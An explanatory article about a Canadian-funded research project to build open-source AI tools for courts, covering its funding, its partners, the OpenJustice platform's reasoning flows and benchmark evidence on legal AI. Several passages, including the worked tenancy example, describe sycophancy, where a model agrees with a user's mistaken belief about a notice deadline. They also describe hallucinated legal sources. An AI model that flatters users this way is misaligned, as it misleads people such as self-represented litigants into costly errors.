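# Courtroom Intelligence: the Canadian-funded project to build open-source AI for courts

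## The award and the project it pays for

"Courtroom Intelligence: Co-Designing AI for Courts" is a Canadian research project to build open-source artificial intelligence (AI) tools for judges and test them with courts. Samuel Dahan, an associate professor of law at Queen's University in Kingston, Ontario, leads the project. In 2026 the Natural Sciences and Engineering Research Council of Canada (NSERC), a federal agency that funds university research, awarded him 498,885 Canadian dollars over five years for the work. Dahan directs the Conflict Analytics Lab, a research group at Queen's. The project extends OpenJustice, a platform the lab launched in 2023 that lawyers can use to build AI tools for legal tasks.

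The award became public on 7 July 2026, when Mélanie Joly, the federal industry minister, announced $630 million for researchers across Canada in *$630 million for Science and Research* (2026). According to NSERC's *Minister Joly announces over $630 million federal investment in Canadian research*, $546.4 million of the total went to 2,312 individual researchers through ordinary Discovery Grants. Only $4.7 million went to the 13 projects under Discovery Horizons, the NSERC programme for research that joins science or engineering with at least one discipline outside them. Dahan's project is one of the 13 and receives a little over a tenth of that money. Queen's published its own list of awards the same day, and Stein (2026), in *Queen's researchers awarded over $14 million for natural sciences and engineering research*, confirmed the project's title, amount and five-year term. It is the university's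 only Discovery Horizons grant on the list and the second-largest item, after $575,000 for a chemist's work on metal nanoclusters.

Nearly all public detail about the project's content comes from one news story by the law faculty, Queen's Law. The Canadian legal publication Law Times published *OpenJustice founder Samuel Dahan gets funds for global study* on 27 July. That report closely follows the faculty's account and, as of early December 2026, appears to be the latest publication about the project.

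Dahan's team will design, pilot and evaluate tools. The full headline in Law Times calls the project a "global study on courts' use of AI". "Global" is accurate, since the partners come from several countries, but "study" suggests a survey of what courts are doing with AI, and neither account describes one.

### What the team plans to build

A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is an AI system that learns from large amounts of text and produces text in reply to a request. The best-known fault of such models in legal work is hallucination, the presentation of a false statement or an invented source as real. Chagas (2025), in *Unlocking the power of AI for legal applications*, put the hallucination rate of current legal AI at up to 66 per cent, but did not name the test behind the figure, so it is weak evidence about any particular product. The same article describes a second fault,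 sycophancy, which is a model's tendency to agree with what the user already believes.

Both faults are most dangerous to self-represented litigants, who have no lawyer to catch a bad answer. Queen's Law reports that courts face a growing number of these litigants, and that unreliable AI adds flawed filings and delays to the load. As evidence of need, it says that 78 per cent of people in Canada with serious legal problems get no help. Its earlier story, *Conflict Analytics Lab funded to improve client access to Pro Bono Ontario services*, gave the same figure for people who cannot afford a lawyer. These are different quantities, since some people who cannot pay do get help, and neither story names the survey. The need is surely large, but the figure is only a loose measure of it.

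Dahan argues that developers have built legal AI around databases of statutes and judgments, which leave out much of what lawyers and judges know. According to Queen's Law, more than 90 per cent of legal disputes end without a formal court ruling. He proposes the reasoning flow, a sequence of legal steps that a lawyer or judge lays out in a visual editor and the AI then follows. A judge could then inspect each step instead of just accepting or rejecting a finished answer. The faculty reports that early pilots of this method reduced errors "significantly", but gives no numbers.

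The project applies the method in two main areas, drafting and fabricated evidence. For drafting, the team plans tools that help judges write structured, standardised reasons, with the legal analysis already in the template. It expects the largest benefit in courts that decide many similar cases. Fabricated evidence includes deepfakes, which are images, videos or recordings made or altered with AI to look or sound real. A judge who suspects a deepfake today often has to rely on costly expert testimony. The team will examine methods that combine signals from the picture, the sound and the metadata (the information a file carries about its own origin), and will link the result to the legal test for admitting evidence. Queen's Law first describes this part more cautiously than the drafting part, saying the project will "explore and evaluate" methods, but a few lines later it says more firmly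 that the platform "will help courts identify manipulated evidence".

Another set of tools is meant to compare decisions and detect what the project calls doctrinal drift, in which courts come to apply the same legal rule unevenly. The tools would combine statistics with AI analysis of judges' reasoning to show where courts are applying a precedent differently. They would be harder to get right than a drafting aid, because two decisions that look inconsistent may rest on different facts. The faculty's account does not explain how the tools would distinguish such cases from real inconsistencies.

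Everything is to be open source, so that courts, legal-aid organisations and researchers can read the code and adapt it. The choice of underlying language model is a separate question. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run on their own computers, so a court using one could keep confidential files in its own building. A frontier model is one of the most capable currently available, and usually a large company runs it on its own machines. Queen's Law cites research by Dahan's lab suggesting that smaller open-weight models, given structured legal reasoning, can match and sometimes beat much larger frontier models at a fraction of the cost. Much of the case for the project depends on that claim, because a court that needs a frontier model for acceptable results would again depend on an outside supplier.

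The team has promised to deliver new benchmarks for judicial AI (standard tests for comparing systems), policy guidance for courts and regulators, and a "validated" open-source platform ready for wider use by the end of the five years. It plans to move from design and pilots to full evaluation. The faculty's account does not give dates for these stages, the number of courts in the pilots, or the result that would count as validation.

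### What Discovery Horizons pays for

It is unusual for a law professor to hold a science grant, but this one was awarded through Discovery Horizons, NSERC's programme for interdisciplinary research. Canada's three federal research councils are NSERC, the Social Sciences and Humanities Research Council (SSHRC) and the Canadian Institutes of Health Research. A proposal that falls between their fields can do badly with reviewers who know only one side of it, so in 2021 the councils set up a joint committee for interdisciplinary work. NSERC applicants reach that committee through Discovery Horizons.

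The competition behind Dahan's award opened in 2025. *Discovery Horizons & Tri-Agency Interdisciplinary Peer Review Committee* (Le Floc'h, 2025), a set of slides by an NSERC programme officer, gives the deadlines as 16 June for letters of intent and 20 October for full applications. Applicants had to show in the letter that their project needed review by the joint committee and that its disciplines were inseparable. A project that would split neatly into separate law and computing proposals scored low. Applicants invited by NSERC to continue then wrote a proposal of up to ten pages, which the committee judged on the merit of the research, the expected outcomes and the applicants' record.

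The odds of winning a Discovery Horizons grant have varied widely. In 2022, the first year, NSERC received 842 letters and made 10 awards. It then stopped researchers from holding the grant together with an ordinary Discovery Grant, and by 2024 the number of letters had dropped to 81, of which 15 led to awards. Le Floc'h puts the 2024 success rate at the full-application stage at 45 per cent. The competition has therefore been selective in recent years, but much less so than in 2022. Winning it means that an expert committee with members from several fields judged the plan worth funding, but doesn't show whether the tools work.

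Ontario Tech University's *NSERC Discovery Horizons Grants*, which reproduces the terms of the 2025 round, states that a proposal's primary objective must be to advance knowledge in the natural sciences or engineering. It also excludes proposals that rely solely on existing scientific methods or tools. NSERC's page for the 2026 round, *Discovery Horizons*, has both rules in the same terms. A team that put a courtroom interface on an off-the-shelf language model would therefore not qualify. Somebody without a science background may lead, provided a researcher from science or engineering applies too. The announcements do not name Dahan's co-applicants, but an obvious candidate is OpenJustice co-founder Xiaodan Zhu, a machine-learning researcher in electrical and computer engineering at Queen's.

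The public description of the project doesn't quite fit these rules, because it is mostly about what courts would gain. The most likely scientific contributions are the methods for representing legal reasoning in a form a model can use, the detection work, and the benchmarks. Presumably these got more emphasis in the application than in the press coverage.

The award is modest for the plan. It totals $498,885 over five years, an average of $99,777 a year, which is just under the programme's annual maximum of $100,000. NSERC caps annual funding at $50,000 for a single applicant, $75,000 for two people and $100,000 for three or more. The 2025 terms had the same overall range and also tied funding to team size. If they set the same limits for each team size, Dahan has at least two co-applicants.

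Queen's Law expects more than 20 trainees, from undergraduates to postdoctoral fellows, to take part in each of the five years. Even if the team spent the whole grant on them, that would come to less than $5,000 per trainee per year, and one full-time doctoral student costs several times as much. (Law Times reports more than 20 trainees across all five years, which would allow roughly $25,000 each in total, but the faculty explicitly says more than 20 each year.) Most of the trainees will therefore have to work part-time, earn course credit or be paid from other grants. NSERC allows the use of other grants as long as two funders do not cover the same expense.

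### The partners

The Smith School of Business and the Department of Electrical and Computer Engineering at Queen's take part alongside the law faculty. The outside academic partners are Toronto Metropolitan University, McGill University, Harvard Law School, University College London and one listed as "Leiden University / Council of Europe". The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation based in Strasbourg. The judicial participants are Thomas Cromwell, a former justice of the Supreme Court of Canada; the Cour de cassation, France's highest court for civil and criminal cases; and the Hong Kong Judiciary.

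Each partner's role is much less clear. Queen's Law says the group has expertise in law, computer science, linguistics and social science, and that trainees will come from the collaborating universities, but it assigns no task to any named partner. Dahan calls the project "truly co-designed with courts" and speaks of working directly with judges, clerks and practitioners. The published accounts would be consistent with the Cour de cassation trying the tools on its own files, lending a few clerks for interviews, or sending somebody to an annual workshop.

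Under the grant terms, only Canadian academics who are eligible to hold NSERC funds can be applicants or co-applicants. Others can join as collaborators, who help with the research but cannot use the grant money. Le Floc'h notes that collaborators may be in Canada or abroad. Harvard, University College London, Leiden and both foreign court systems therefore have to cover their own costs. This is a real constraint for a project whose main selling point is co-design, because the grant cannot pay for the hours of a judge or clerk in Paris or Hong Kong. Their involvement depends on whether their own institutions continue to think it worth the time.

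### Earlier money and the computing plan

The NSERC award adds to what Queen's Law describes as more than $2 million in earlier funding for OpenJustice. The best-documented part of that earlier funding is a package of just over $1.3 million from July 2025. Grants from NSERC's Alliance Advantage programme and from Mitacs Accelerate supplied $462,160, SSHRC supplied $400,000, and project partners supplied the remaining $440,000 or so. Law Times' *Councils invest $1.3 million in legal-focused AI project OpenJustice* credited the whole package to the federal research councils, which contradicts the article's own figures. Mitacs is also separate from the councils, as a non-profit organisation that supports research placements.

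Queen's Law's version of the 2025 story names two commercial partners. Miller Thomson, a Canadian law firm, was to develop a custom model with the lab, using the firm's own data. Deel, a technology company that works on employment compliance, was to test tools for classifying workers and for extracting relevant points from case law. The story does not break down the partners' share or specify how much of it was cash and how much was staff time or data.

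The reported totals do not quite match. The Law Foundation of Ontario later gave $467,000 for a legal-aid tool. Together with the 2025 package, that makes about $1.77 million, less than the "more than $2 million". But in its story on that grant, Queen's Law put the funding from NSERC and project partners alone at more than $1.8 million, and adding the grant to that figure gives well over $2 million. Either the partners' contributions grew after July 2025 or the two stories' figures cover different things.

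Dahan told Queen's Law that the lab is preparing a much larger proposal, for a project of roughly $3.9 million to build "dedicated, sovereign computing" and secure data storage for legal AI. Courts, legal-aid organisations and law firms could then develop and run open-weight models on Canadian machines. The lab intends to submit the proposal to the 2027 Innovation Fund of the Canada Foundation for Innovation, which pays for research equipment and facilities.

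That fund would cover at most 40 per cent of the project's eligible costs, or about $1.56 million, according to the Canada Foundation for Innovation's *Innovation Fund*. The foundation would add 30 per cent of its contribution for operation and maintenance. The lab would have to find the other $2.3 million or so, typically from the province, the university or industry. The foundation received 273 notices of intent requesting about $995 million in total, roughly three times the $325 million it has to give.

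The type of project may be a harder problem than the price. The Canada Foundation for Innovation's *2027 Innovation Fund Call for proposals* (2026) rules out proposals that are predominantly for major shared computing infrastructure, because the Digital Research Alliance of Canada looks after those needs. The foundation also expects any advanced computing equipment worth more than $100,000 to become part of a national platform. A system that many courts, clinics and firms would share looks close to the excluded kind, so the lab will have to present it as equipment for a particular research programme. Because the national platform is Canadian, the system should still be "sovereign" under these rules, but it might not be "dedicated".

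Full proposals are due on 2 February 2027, and the foundation's board will decide that November. Any court pilots before then will have to run on other machines.

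## How OpenJustice works

OpenJustice began as a plan to train a language model on law, but it is now mainly a tool that lawyers use to tell an existing model how to proceed. Parts of the first design survive in the current platform. The Conflict Analytics Lab started work on it in January 2021 and dates its launch to March 2023, although Queen's Law did not announce the launch until 20 September that year.

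### The 2023 design

*OpenJustice.ai* (Dahan, Bhambhoria and colleagues, 2023) describes a question-answering system that combines a search of legal texts with several layers of training. The search uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program fetches documents relevant to a question and the model answers from them. When someone asks about severance pay, for instance, the system scans a database of legal texts, ranks the results by relevance and jurisdiction, and gives the model the best matches. The model doesn't have to rely only on its training, and a lawyer can check the answer against the same documents.

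Dahan and colleagues wrote that this feature ensures factual accuracy and removes the need for manual verification. A few lines later, they called citation an unresolved question in computer science and said it was unclear why language models fail to cite accurately. These statements conflict, because somebody has to check the citations if a model may get them wrong. The second is safer to rely on, since retrieval only controls what the model receives. The search can return a repealed statute or a case from the wrong province, and a model with the right document can still misread it or add a claim that the document doesn't support. In a later story on the lab's legal-aid project, Queen's Law cited research in which legal AI products got at least one query in six wrong.

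The training has three layers. In the first, a program hides some of the words in raw legal text and the model learns to predict them. The hidden words serve as the correct answers, so nobody has to label the text. This teaches the model the usual patterns of legal writing, but not how to answer a client. The second layer, instruction fine-tuning, uses questions paired with good answers. The lab had collected thousands of these pairs since 2019. In the third layer, lawyers and law students use the system and correct wrong answers or citations, and their corrections are used for further training.

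The 2023 paper also proposed joining open and private data. Law schools, clinics and other legal users would improve an open model, while companies would adapt their own versions with data they could not disclose. Dahan and colleagues expected the two systems to "learn from each other", but did not explain how the open model could do so without exposing confidential information. A model trained on confidential files can sometimes reproduce parts of them, so a court with sealed records would need that explanation before contributing any data. The plan for a custom model with Miller Thomson continues the idea of private versions.

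The paper also described some more unusual features. One, called multiplicity, was that the system should offer several legal solutions to a problem, since lawyers often disagree and many questions have no single correct answer. Another was help with negotiation. A database of judgments may indicate how much an employer owes a dismissed worker, but not what an apology or a letter of recommendation might be worth in reaching a settlement.

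### From training a model to writing its steps

In *Evaluating AI for Law*, Bhambhoria, Dahan and colleagues (2024) considered three ways to build a legal model: train a large one from scratch, adapt an existing one, or train a small one. They doubted that the first was worth its cost, because BloombergGPT, a model built for finance, had done no better than the general-purpose GPT-4. The lab was experimenting with the other two.

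By February 2025 the emphasis had moved to letting lawyers put their own knowledge and reasoning into a model of their choice, such as GPT or Claude. Queen's Law reported that a third version of OpenJustice, due that summer, would allow this. One advantage is that a lawyer's work can carry over when a better model comes out, so the lab doesn't have to repeat the legal training from the beginning.

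*CoDial*, a technical paper by Shayanfar, Luo and colleagues (2025), gives the most detailed public description of the method. Dahan and OpenJustice co-founder Xiaodan Zhu are among the co-authors, and Luo is the platform's AI research lead, according to National Law Review's *Chu-Fei Luo*. Qu, a student who worked on the platform for a summer, also describes CoDial and its "dialogue flow system" as part of the research within OpenJustice. The lab now uses the term "reasoning flow", which appears to mean much the same thing. The details here describe the research system, because the published accounts do not establish that the live platform runs CoDial's code.

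A flow is a diagram of boxes and arrows. There are three main kinds of box:

- A request box lists facts that the system needs from the user. The expert describes each fact, gives example answers and can add a rule for when to ask.
- An action box calls something outside the conversation, such as a database search, a calculation or another language model.
- An inform box contains a message with blanks to fill in, and can end with a question for the user to confirm.

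The arrows can have conditions written in ordinary language. The expert also writes a few general replies, such as a greeting and a message saying that the system can't help.

A language model then translates the diagram into a program. CoDial uses Colang, a programming language from the chipmaker NVIDIA for writing guardrails, which are rules that limit what a chatbot may do. In the researchers' tests, 86 per cent of the programs that GPT-4o wrote passed a syntax check, and the team regenerated programs that failed to run. A program can pass that check without matching the diagram. The researchers had to give the model follow-up instructions to revise its conditions to fit the boxes, which improved the results. A lawyer who has approved a diagram therefore still needs to test the program.

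When a user writes a message, a second and often smaller model checks each fact in the flow separately to see whether the user has just given a value for it. The program stores the results. If the user changes an earlier fact, the program clears whatever depended on the old one. It then runs through a series of if-conditions to find where the conversation is in the diagram and what should happen next. If no condition produces a reply, the model chooses from the available actions itself. In one set of tests, it chose about a quarter of the actions this way, and most of those were routine replies such as saying goodbye or declining a request.

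In one test conversation, a bank customer reported suspicious transfers and gave an account number and PIN, but no name. CoDial asked for the name. A comparison system that left more of the decision to the model went straight on to the fraud report. Shayanfar and colleagues call the example cherry-picked, but it fairly illustrates the method's purpose. All of their tests used everyday service conversations, such as booking a taxi or planning a party. The facts in those conversations are mostly names, places and times, which are much easier to store as values than whether a landlord "ignored" a request for repairs.

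Reasoning flows are also in tension with the lab's earlier criticism of legal AI. In 2024 Bhambhoria and colleagues objected that language models treat legal issues as algorithmic, even though different judges often resolve the same situation differently. A reasoning flow is itself an algorithm, and it can include a branch for each of two competing readings of a statute only if its author thinks of both and draws them. The multiplicity promised in 2023 now depends largely on whoever writes the flow.

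### What an audit can establish

In Queen's Law's account of the court project, Dahan says that reasoning flows make the AI's outputs "explainable, auditable, and aligned with legal standards". A system built like CoDial can keep the diagram, the program, the facts stored after each message, the results of outside calls and the reply. Someone reviewing a case could then see which rule the program applied and what facts it had at the time. In Shayanfar and colleagues' example of a party-planning conversation, the system asks how many guests are coming, and a reader can trace that question to a line of code that looks for missing details.

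A record of steps does not prove that the answer depended on them. When ordinary code chooses the next step, that dependence is built in, because a different stored value sends the program down a different branch. But when a language model writes a legal analysis under an expert's headings, it could reach a conclusion because of how the user phrased the question and then produce steps to fit, and the log would look just as complete. *LawFlow* (2025), a dataset of law students' complete workflows on business-formation tasks, acknowledges a similar limit in its comparison with language models. The researchers could capture the models' visible sequence of actions, but not their internal reasoning.

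One of the CoDial experiments suggests that having a program enforce an expert's steps works much better than putting them in a prompt. The researchers removed the code that chooses the next step and gave the model a simplified flow as text, along with the stored facts. On STAR, a benchmark of service conversations, the share of correct next steps fell from 60 to 47 per cent. The lab's phrase about embedding reasoning into any language model could describe either method, so a court should ask which one OpenJustice uses.

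A lawyer can test whether the advice depends on a particular step by changing that step and running the case again. If the lawyer changes a notice period in the flow from 60 days to 30 and the advice stays the same, the advice did not depend on that step. Separate, editable steps make this test much easier than it would be with an ordinary chatbot. The test doesn't show whether the model understood the facts correctly, and understanding facts was a major weakness of CoDial. On MultiWOZ, a set of conversations mostly about bookings, CoDial's success rate rose from 55 to 75 per cent when the researchers supplied the correct facts instead of having the model extract them.

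It is also unclear how well judges could carry out such an audit. CoDial's human study had three participants, all graduate students with some background in computing. They rated its output 4.3 out of 5 for ease of understanding, against 2.5 for an older system. Their confidence that they could fix a bad response after seeing the code averaged 3.3 out of 5, a little above "moderately confident". Judges and clerks would presumably work with the diagram, which should be easier to read than code, but the study did not test that.

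### A tenant's question, step by step

A tenancy question that Bhambhoria and colleagues printed as an example is a good test of the method. It comes from LegalQA, their collection of more than 2,000 laypeople's questions with answers by law students. The tenant's management company has neglected a flooding problem, and the tenant does not want to stay. The company has offered another 12 months at $50 more a month and wants notice by 1 March if the tenant is leaving. The lease runs out at the end of April and, according to the tenant, requires notice only by 31 March. The tenant wants as much time as possible to find a new home without paying for two at once, and asks whether to write back that the company can expect an answer by 31 March.

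The law student answered that in Ontario a tenant with a fixed-term lease must give at least 60 days' notice before it ends. Otherwise the tenancy continues, month by month unless the agreement provides otherwise. The student did not apply this rule to the dates. Sixty days before 30 April is 1 March, the date the company asked for, while notice on 31 March would come only 30 days before the lease ends. Under the student's rule, the tenant's belief would therefore be wrong in Ontario, unless a lease can validly set a shorter notice period. The student did not address whether it can, but the instructions asked for answers of 200 to 300 characters, which left little room to do so.

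The tenant may not have lived in Ontario. The questions came from a Reddit forum, and the researchers told their students, who were trained in Canadian law, to treat questions about American law as if they had arisen in Canada where possible. The printed question does not name a province or state, and 31 March may have been correct in the tenant's jurisdiction. Bhambhoria and colleagues warn about such differences, noting that "layoff" means a suspension in Canada and a termination in the United States. Any usable flow has to establish first which jurisdiction applies.

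With CoDial's kinds of boxes, a flow for this question could look like this, assuming that the home is in Ontario:

| Step | What the expert writes | Result in this case |
|---|---|---|
| Place | Ask where the home is. Continue only if it is in Ontario. | Ontario |
| Tenancy | Ask whether the lease has a fixed term and when it ends. | Fixed term, ending 30 April |
| Lease clause | Ask what the lease requires. Store this separately from the legal deadline. | Notice by 31 March |
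| Legal rule | Fetch the statute and apply its notice period. | At least 60 days, according to the student's answer |
| Calculation | Count back from the end date in ordinary code. | 1 March |
| Conflict | If the two dates differ, apply the rule on whether a lease can shorten the period. | The expert must settle this; if it cannot, 1 March applies |
| Advice | Give the deadline and explain what happens if the tenant misses it. | Give notice by 1 March, or the tenancy continues |

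A sycophantic system would fail here because the tenant has already suggested the answer, writing "contractually, I don't think we're obligated to". The system could easily agree, quote the lease in support, and draft a polite email to the company. If the Ontario rule applied, the tenant would miss the deadline and could end up paying rent on two homes, which they were trying to avoid.

The flow calculates the date without using the tenant's opinion, and the conflict step detects the disagreement with the lease. The model could still make a mistake earlier, when it extracts the facts. If the expert had drawn a single box called "notice deadline", the model might well have stored 31 March there because the tenant said so, and the program would have had nothing to compare it with. Keeping the lease clause separate from the legal deadline helps prevent this error.

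The method offers no protection if the expert gets the rule wrong. Suppose the expert writes 30 days into the flow instead of 60. Counting back 30 days from 30 April gives 31 March, the date in the lease. The program would find no conflict and confirm the tenant's mistake, with a record of every step. It would also repeat the wrong rule to every other Ontario tenant with a fixed-term lease who used it. But the error would be in one visible place, where a second lawyer could find it and correct it for all later users. Flows would need regular review anyway, since a correct rule can become wrong when the legislature changes it.

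A different problem is that the student's answer appears to cite an unsuitable source for a rule on ending a lease. Judging by its address, the linked page, on the website of the law firm Siskinds, is about pet custody in Ontario. Ontario's Residential Tenancies Act would be the obvious source. The researchers had asked for a link to a reliable source with each answer, described the answers as vetted by legal experts, and chose this one to print. One bad link doesn't establish how common such errors are in the collection, but it does make the reviewers' comments on GPT-4 harder to interpret, because several of them preferred the human answers partly for having citations. A program that only checked whether the link worked could miss the error, so a person or a more capable program has to compare the page with the claim.

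### DALLMA's division between rules and model

Other researchers have combined fixed legal steps with a language model. *Dallma* (Westermann, 2024) introduced a framework in which a legal expert writes a template containing text and logical rules. A user or a language model supplies the missing information when the tool runs, and the software merges it with the template. Possible uses include filling in forms, giving legal information and constructing arguments.

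*A Demonstration of a Semi-Structured Legal Reasoning Framework* (2026) describes expert systems, an older type of AI program that applies rules written by people, as good at handling legal criteria and the connections between them. It describes language models as more promising for open-textured terms such as "reasonable", where someone has to judge whether the word fits the facts. In the tenancy case, the expert system would handle the 60-day period and the counting of days. The language model might help to assess whether the company's quick fix after the flood was an adequate repair.

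An expert could build the same division in CoDial by putting the calculation in an action box. The main difference is that CoDial organises the work around a conversation and determines what to ask or do next, whereas DALLMA fills in a template. A telephone hotline probably needs something closer to CoDial, and a judge writing reasons something closer to DALLMA. Either system can go wrong if the expert's rules contain a mistake. Both also leave the model with some of the hardest questions, because the parties to a case often disagree about whether something was reasonable or adequate. The division lets a reader see where the model made a judgment and give that part more attention.

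### What "open" means here

The lab has described OpenJustice as open-access, open-source and expert-restricted. The 2023 launch announcement called it open-access, which means that people can use the service without paying. The paper by Dahan and colleagues called it open-source, which concerns the code and the licence to reuse it. A year later Bhambhoria and colleagues proposed a system that would be "open-access, yet expert-restricted", with use limited to people who have a legal background because their feedback would be more valuable. A preview version of the platform's website, the Conflict Analytics Lab's *OpenJustice*, calls the platform open-source and invites lawyers and legal professionals with an institutional email address to sign up, so a tenant without a lawyer could not use it directly on those terms.

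A free account would give users access to OpenJustice, but open source code would also let a court keep running the software if the lab stopped. Dahan has sometimes conflated the two. In *How law students are learning about AI* (National Magazine, 2024), he says that having an open-source model allows the lab to give access to legal-aid organisations, courts and lawyers.

The code is at least partly open. According to Queen's Law, the team released the platform's technology as open source on 16 February 2025, during a hackathon held with Stanford University. Chagas reported in July 2025 that users could change the code to suit their needs. Neither article gives the code's location or licence terms, which a court would need before adapting it. The code and data for CoDial are public on the software-sharing site GitHub, but CoDial is a research program, and a court would need much more to run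 a complete platform.

Outsiders have built things with OpenJustice. National Magazine's *Hacking toward legal innovation* reports that teams at the February hackathon had six hours to make a working program. The winners built a chatbot that collects the facts of an employment problem and maps out relevant cases for a first meeting with a lawyer. That April, a Swiss group presented its own work in *OpenJustice* (Merane, David and colleagues, 2025), using the question of whether police can seize nine grams of cannabis. Its plans included testing differences between cantons and fixing bugs. Chagas counted more than 40 "custom models" made by users since the hackathon. Many are probably existing models with added instructions and documents, since that is what the no-code interface is designed to produce. They are evidence that the editor is usable, but not that its users have seen the source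 code.

Dahan and colleagues called OpenJustice an open-source language model in a 2023 paper, but neither that paper nor the one from 2024 points to downloadable weights (the model's trained parameters). In the third version, whether the weights are open depends on which model the user selects, and GPT and Claude are both closed.

Bhambhoria and colleagues describe OpenJustice's data as an open core of case law and annotated questions, a second layer of user feedback, and a third layer of private data from partners. Opening the first layer would not give a court access to the other two.

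The reasoning flows may be the most important part to publish, because they contain the legal choices. Merane and colleagues describe theirs as "fully transparent" and want the lawyers who write them to receive credit. If a court published its flows, a tenant's lawyer could check whether the program used 60 days or 30, even if the model was closed. Running the whole system inside the courthouse is harder because it requires an open-weight model that can extract the facts and apply the expert's steps reliably enough.

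## Can small open models with expert-written steps match the largest ones?

The project's central technical claim is that a small open-weight model with structured legal reasoning can match, and sometimes beat, a much larger frontier model at a fraction of the cost. Queen's Law attributes this claim to recent research by the Conflict Analytics Lab but names no study, model or task. As with the early pilots, it gives no figures. As of early December 2026, the lab does not appear to have published a study that fits the description.

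The claim compares a small model given expert-written steps with a large model that presumably had none. A proper test would compare the small model with and without the steps, the small model with the steps against the frontier model, and the frontier model with and without the same steps. The last comparison matters because OpenJustice lets users choose the model, so a court that has paid for a good reasoning flow could use it with a frontier model just as easily.

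### The lab's published evidence

The lab's CoDial experiments found that enforced steps worked better than steps in a prompt, but the conversations were about bookings and similar services. In May 2026, the lab hosted a competition on OpenJustice, where the winning team guided a model through a contract step by step. According to Osgoode Hall Law School's *Osgoode and Schulich students win global legal AI competition*, this improved accuracy and reliability over large, unstructured prompts, but the article gives no measurements.

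The lab's main published test of legal answers, from 2024, did not involve reasoning flows. Bhambhoria and colleagues compared GPT-4 Turbo with Mixtral 8x7B, then a leading open-weight model, with 46.7 billion parameters. (Parameters are the numbers a model adjusts during training, and their count roughly indicates the model's size.) The models answered questions from LegalQA, the collection that includes the tenancy case, and the 200 most popular questions on Law Stack Exchange, a public forum. For the forum questions, the top-voted reply served as the expert answer.

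GPT-4 then graded the results by comparing each answer with the expert's and choosing one of five categories:

- The answer contained part of the expert's answer and agreed with it.
- It contained everything in the expert's answer and more, and agreed with it.
- It contained the same details.
- It disagreed with the expert.
- It approached the question so differently that GPT-4 could not compare the two.

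On LegalQA, fewer than 5 per cent of GPT-4's answers were factually wrong. Mixtral did much worse.

The low error rate may understate GPT-4's mistakes, because GPT-4 graded its own answers. If it misunderstood a rule when answering, it could easily misunderstand it again when grading. An answer can also fall into the first category by agreeing with the expert, even if it leaves out the point that decides the case. Law students who reviewed some of the gradings complained that GPT-4 gave few citations and too much irrelevant detail. Bhambhoria and colleagues concluded that law needed its own AI systems. But the open model performed worse in their experiment, which is a reason to try to improve open models but no evidence that the attempt has worked.

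### How unreliable are general systems?

The lab also argues that existing AI is too unreliable for law. In 2025 Chagas quoted a hallucination rate of 66 per cent, but that figure has no traceable origin and matches none of the headline rates in the Stanford research that such figures usually come from.

A still higher figure, 88 per cent, belongs to Llama 2, a model that Meta released in 2023. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, reported in January 2024 on a test that put more than 200,000 queries each to GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Google's PaLM 2. Some queries asked who had written a court opinion, while others asked whether two cases were in tension. LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026) gives the rates from the same line of research as 58 per cent for GPT-4, 69 per cent for GPT-3.5 and 88 per cent for Llama 2. The worst result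 came from an open-weight model, and all of these systems are now about three years old. In March 2026, Vaddi's *Can Small Models Reason About Legal Documents?* still cited the range of 58 to 88 per cent as if it described language models in general.

*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025), a second Stanford study, tested products that search a legal database before answering. Lexis+ AI hallucinated on 17 per cent of queries and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on 33 per cent, against 43 per cent for GPT-4. The Lexis+ AI figure is presumably the source of the "one query in six" in the faculty's legal-aid story. Some answers were free of hallucinations but still not useful. In the paper's 2024 version, Lexis+ AI answered only 65 per cent of queries accurately, and a third product, Ask Practical Law AI, gave incomplete answers to more than 60 per cent.

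More recent evidence is much more favourable to general models. For *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*, Salinas, Frieders and colleagues (2026) recruited 16 contract law professors from 14 American law schools. The professors supplied questions like those students bring to office hours, and the researchers selected 40. Professors and two Google systems, Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, wrote short answers. In 2,918 blind comparisons between an AI answer and a colleague's, the professors chose the one they would rather give to a student.

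The professors chose the AI answer about 75 per cent of the time. They flagged 3.5 per cent of the AI answers as harmful to a student's learning, compared with 12.1 per cent of their colleagues' answers. The preference for AI answers was almost as strong for hypotheticals, where the student has to apply the law to new facts, as for recall questions. Longer answers tended to win, but length and other measurable features of style did not fully explain the preference. The researchers later used another model to judge and rank newer systems, all of which beat the professors on average.

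Dahan told Queen's Law that today's systems are "not designed for the realities of legal reasoning or judicial work". The claim about legal reasoning is hard to defend as a general statement, because the Google systems in the Stanford-led study met the professors' own standard without expert-written steps. The study is much less relevant to judicial work. A student asking a first-year contracts question supplies a few clear facts and has no interest in misleading anyone. A judge has to establish the facts from conflicting evidence and find the law currently in force, while both parties are trying to win. The professors also chose the answers they preferred, which were not necessarily the correct ones.

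Servantez, Lawsky and colleagues (2026) found in *OpenExempt* that models' performance can fall quickly as a legal problem gets longer. Their benchmark has 9,765 items on American bankruptcy law, which lets a debtor protect certain property from creditors, often up to a dollar limit. A model may have to work out which state's law applies based on where the debtor has lived, match each possession to the available exemptions, and then divide the limits among the possessions to protect as much value as possible. The researchers tested 13 models and scored them with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missing and wrong items in an answer.

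On the complete exemption plan, GPT-5 scored 0.93 on the basic set, 0.74 on the intermediate set and 0.40 on the advanced set. Gemma 3, an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters, scored 0.66, 0.14 and 0.01. A small model that looks adequate on simple cases can be useless on complicated ones, and a court that tests a tool only on simple cases would miss this.

### Does structure help a small model?

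Structured prompts often help small models, but the type of structure matters a great deal. Vaddi ran 405 experiments with nine models: seven small open-weight ones, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Each model took three English-language tests with five prompting methods. In one method, chain-of-thought, the model had to identify the key legal concepts, relate them to the question, consider the relevant principles and then answer. This is about the simplest form of expert-written steps.

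Those instructions raised average accuracy from 57.0 to 65.5 per cent on a test of whether a contract clause supports a given statement. But they lowered it from 53.7 to 37.7 per cent on CaseHOLD, where the model has to pick the correct holding of a case from five options. They also worsened results on the third test, which asks which articles of the European Convention on Human Rights a state has violated. No method worked well there, and the best model identified the exact set of articles only 6 per cent of the time.

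Vaddi suggests that many models stopped following the required answer format during long reasoning. The scoring may have exaggerated this problem, because the program took the first valid label when an output contained several. It could therefore have recorded A for a model that discussed option A before settling on C. Showing the model three solved examples was the safest method overall, but it raised the average by only about one percentage point.

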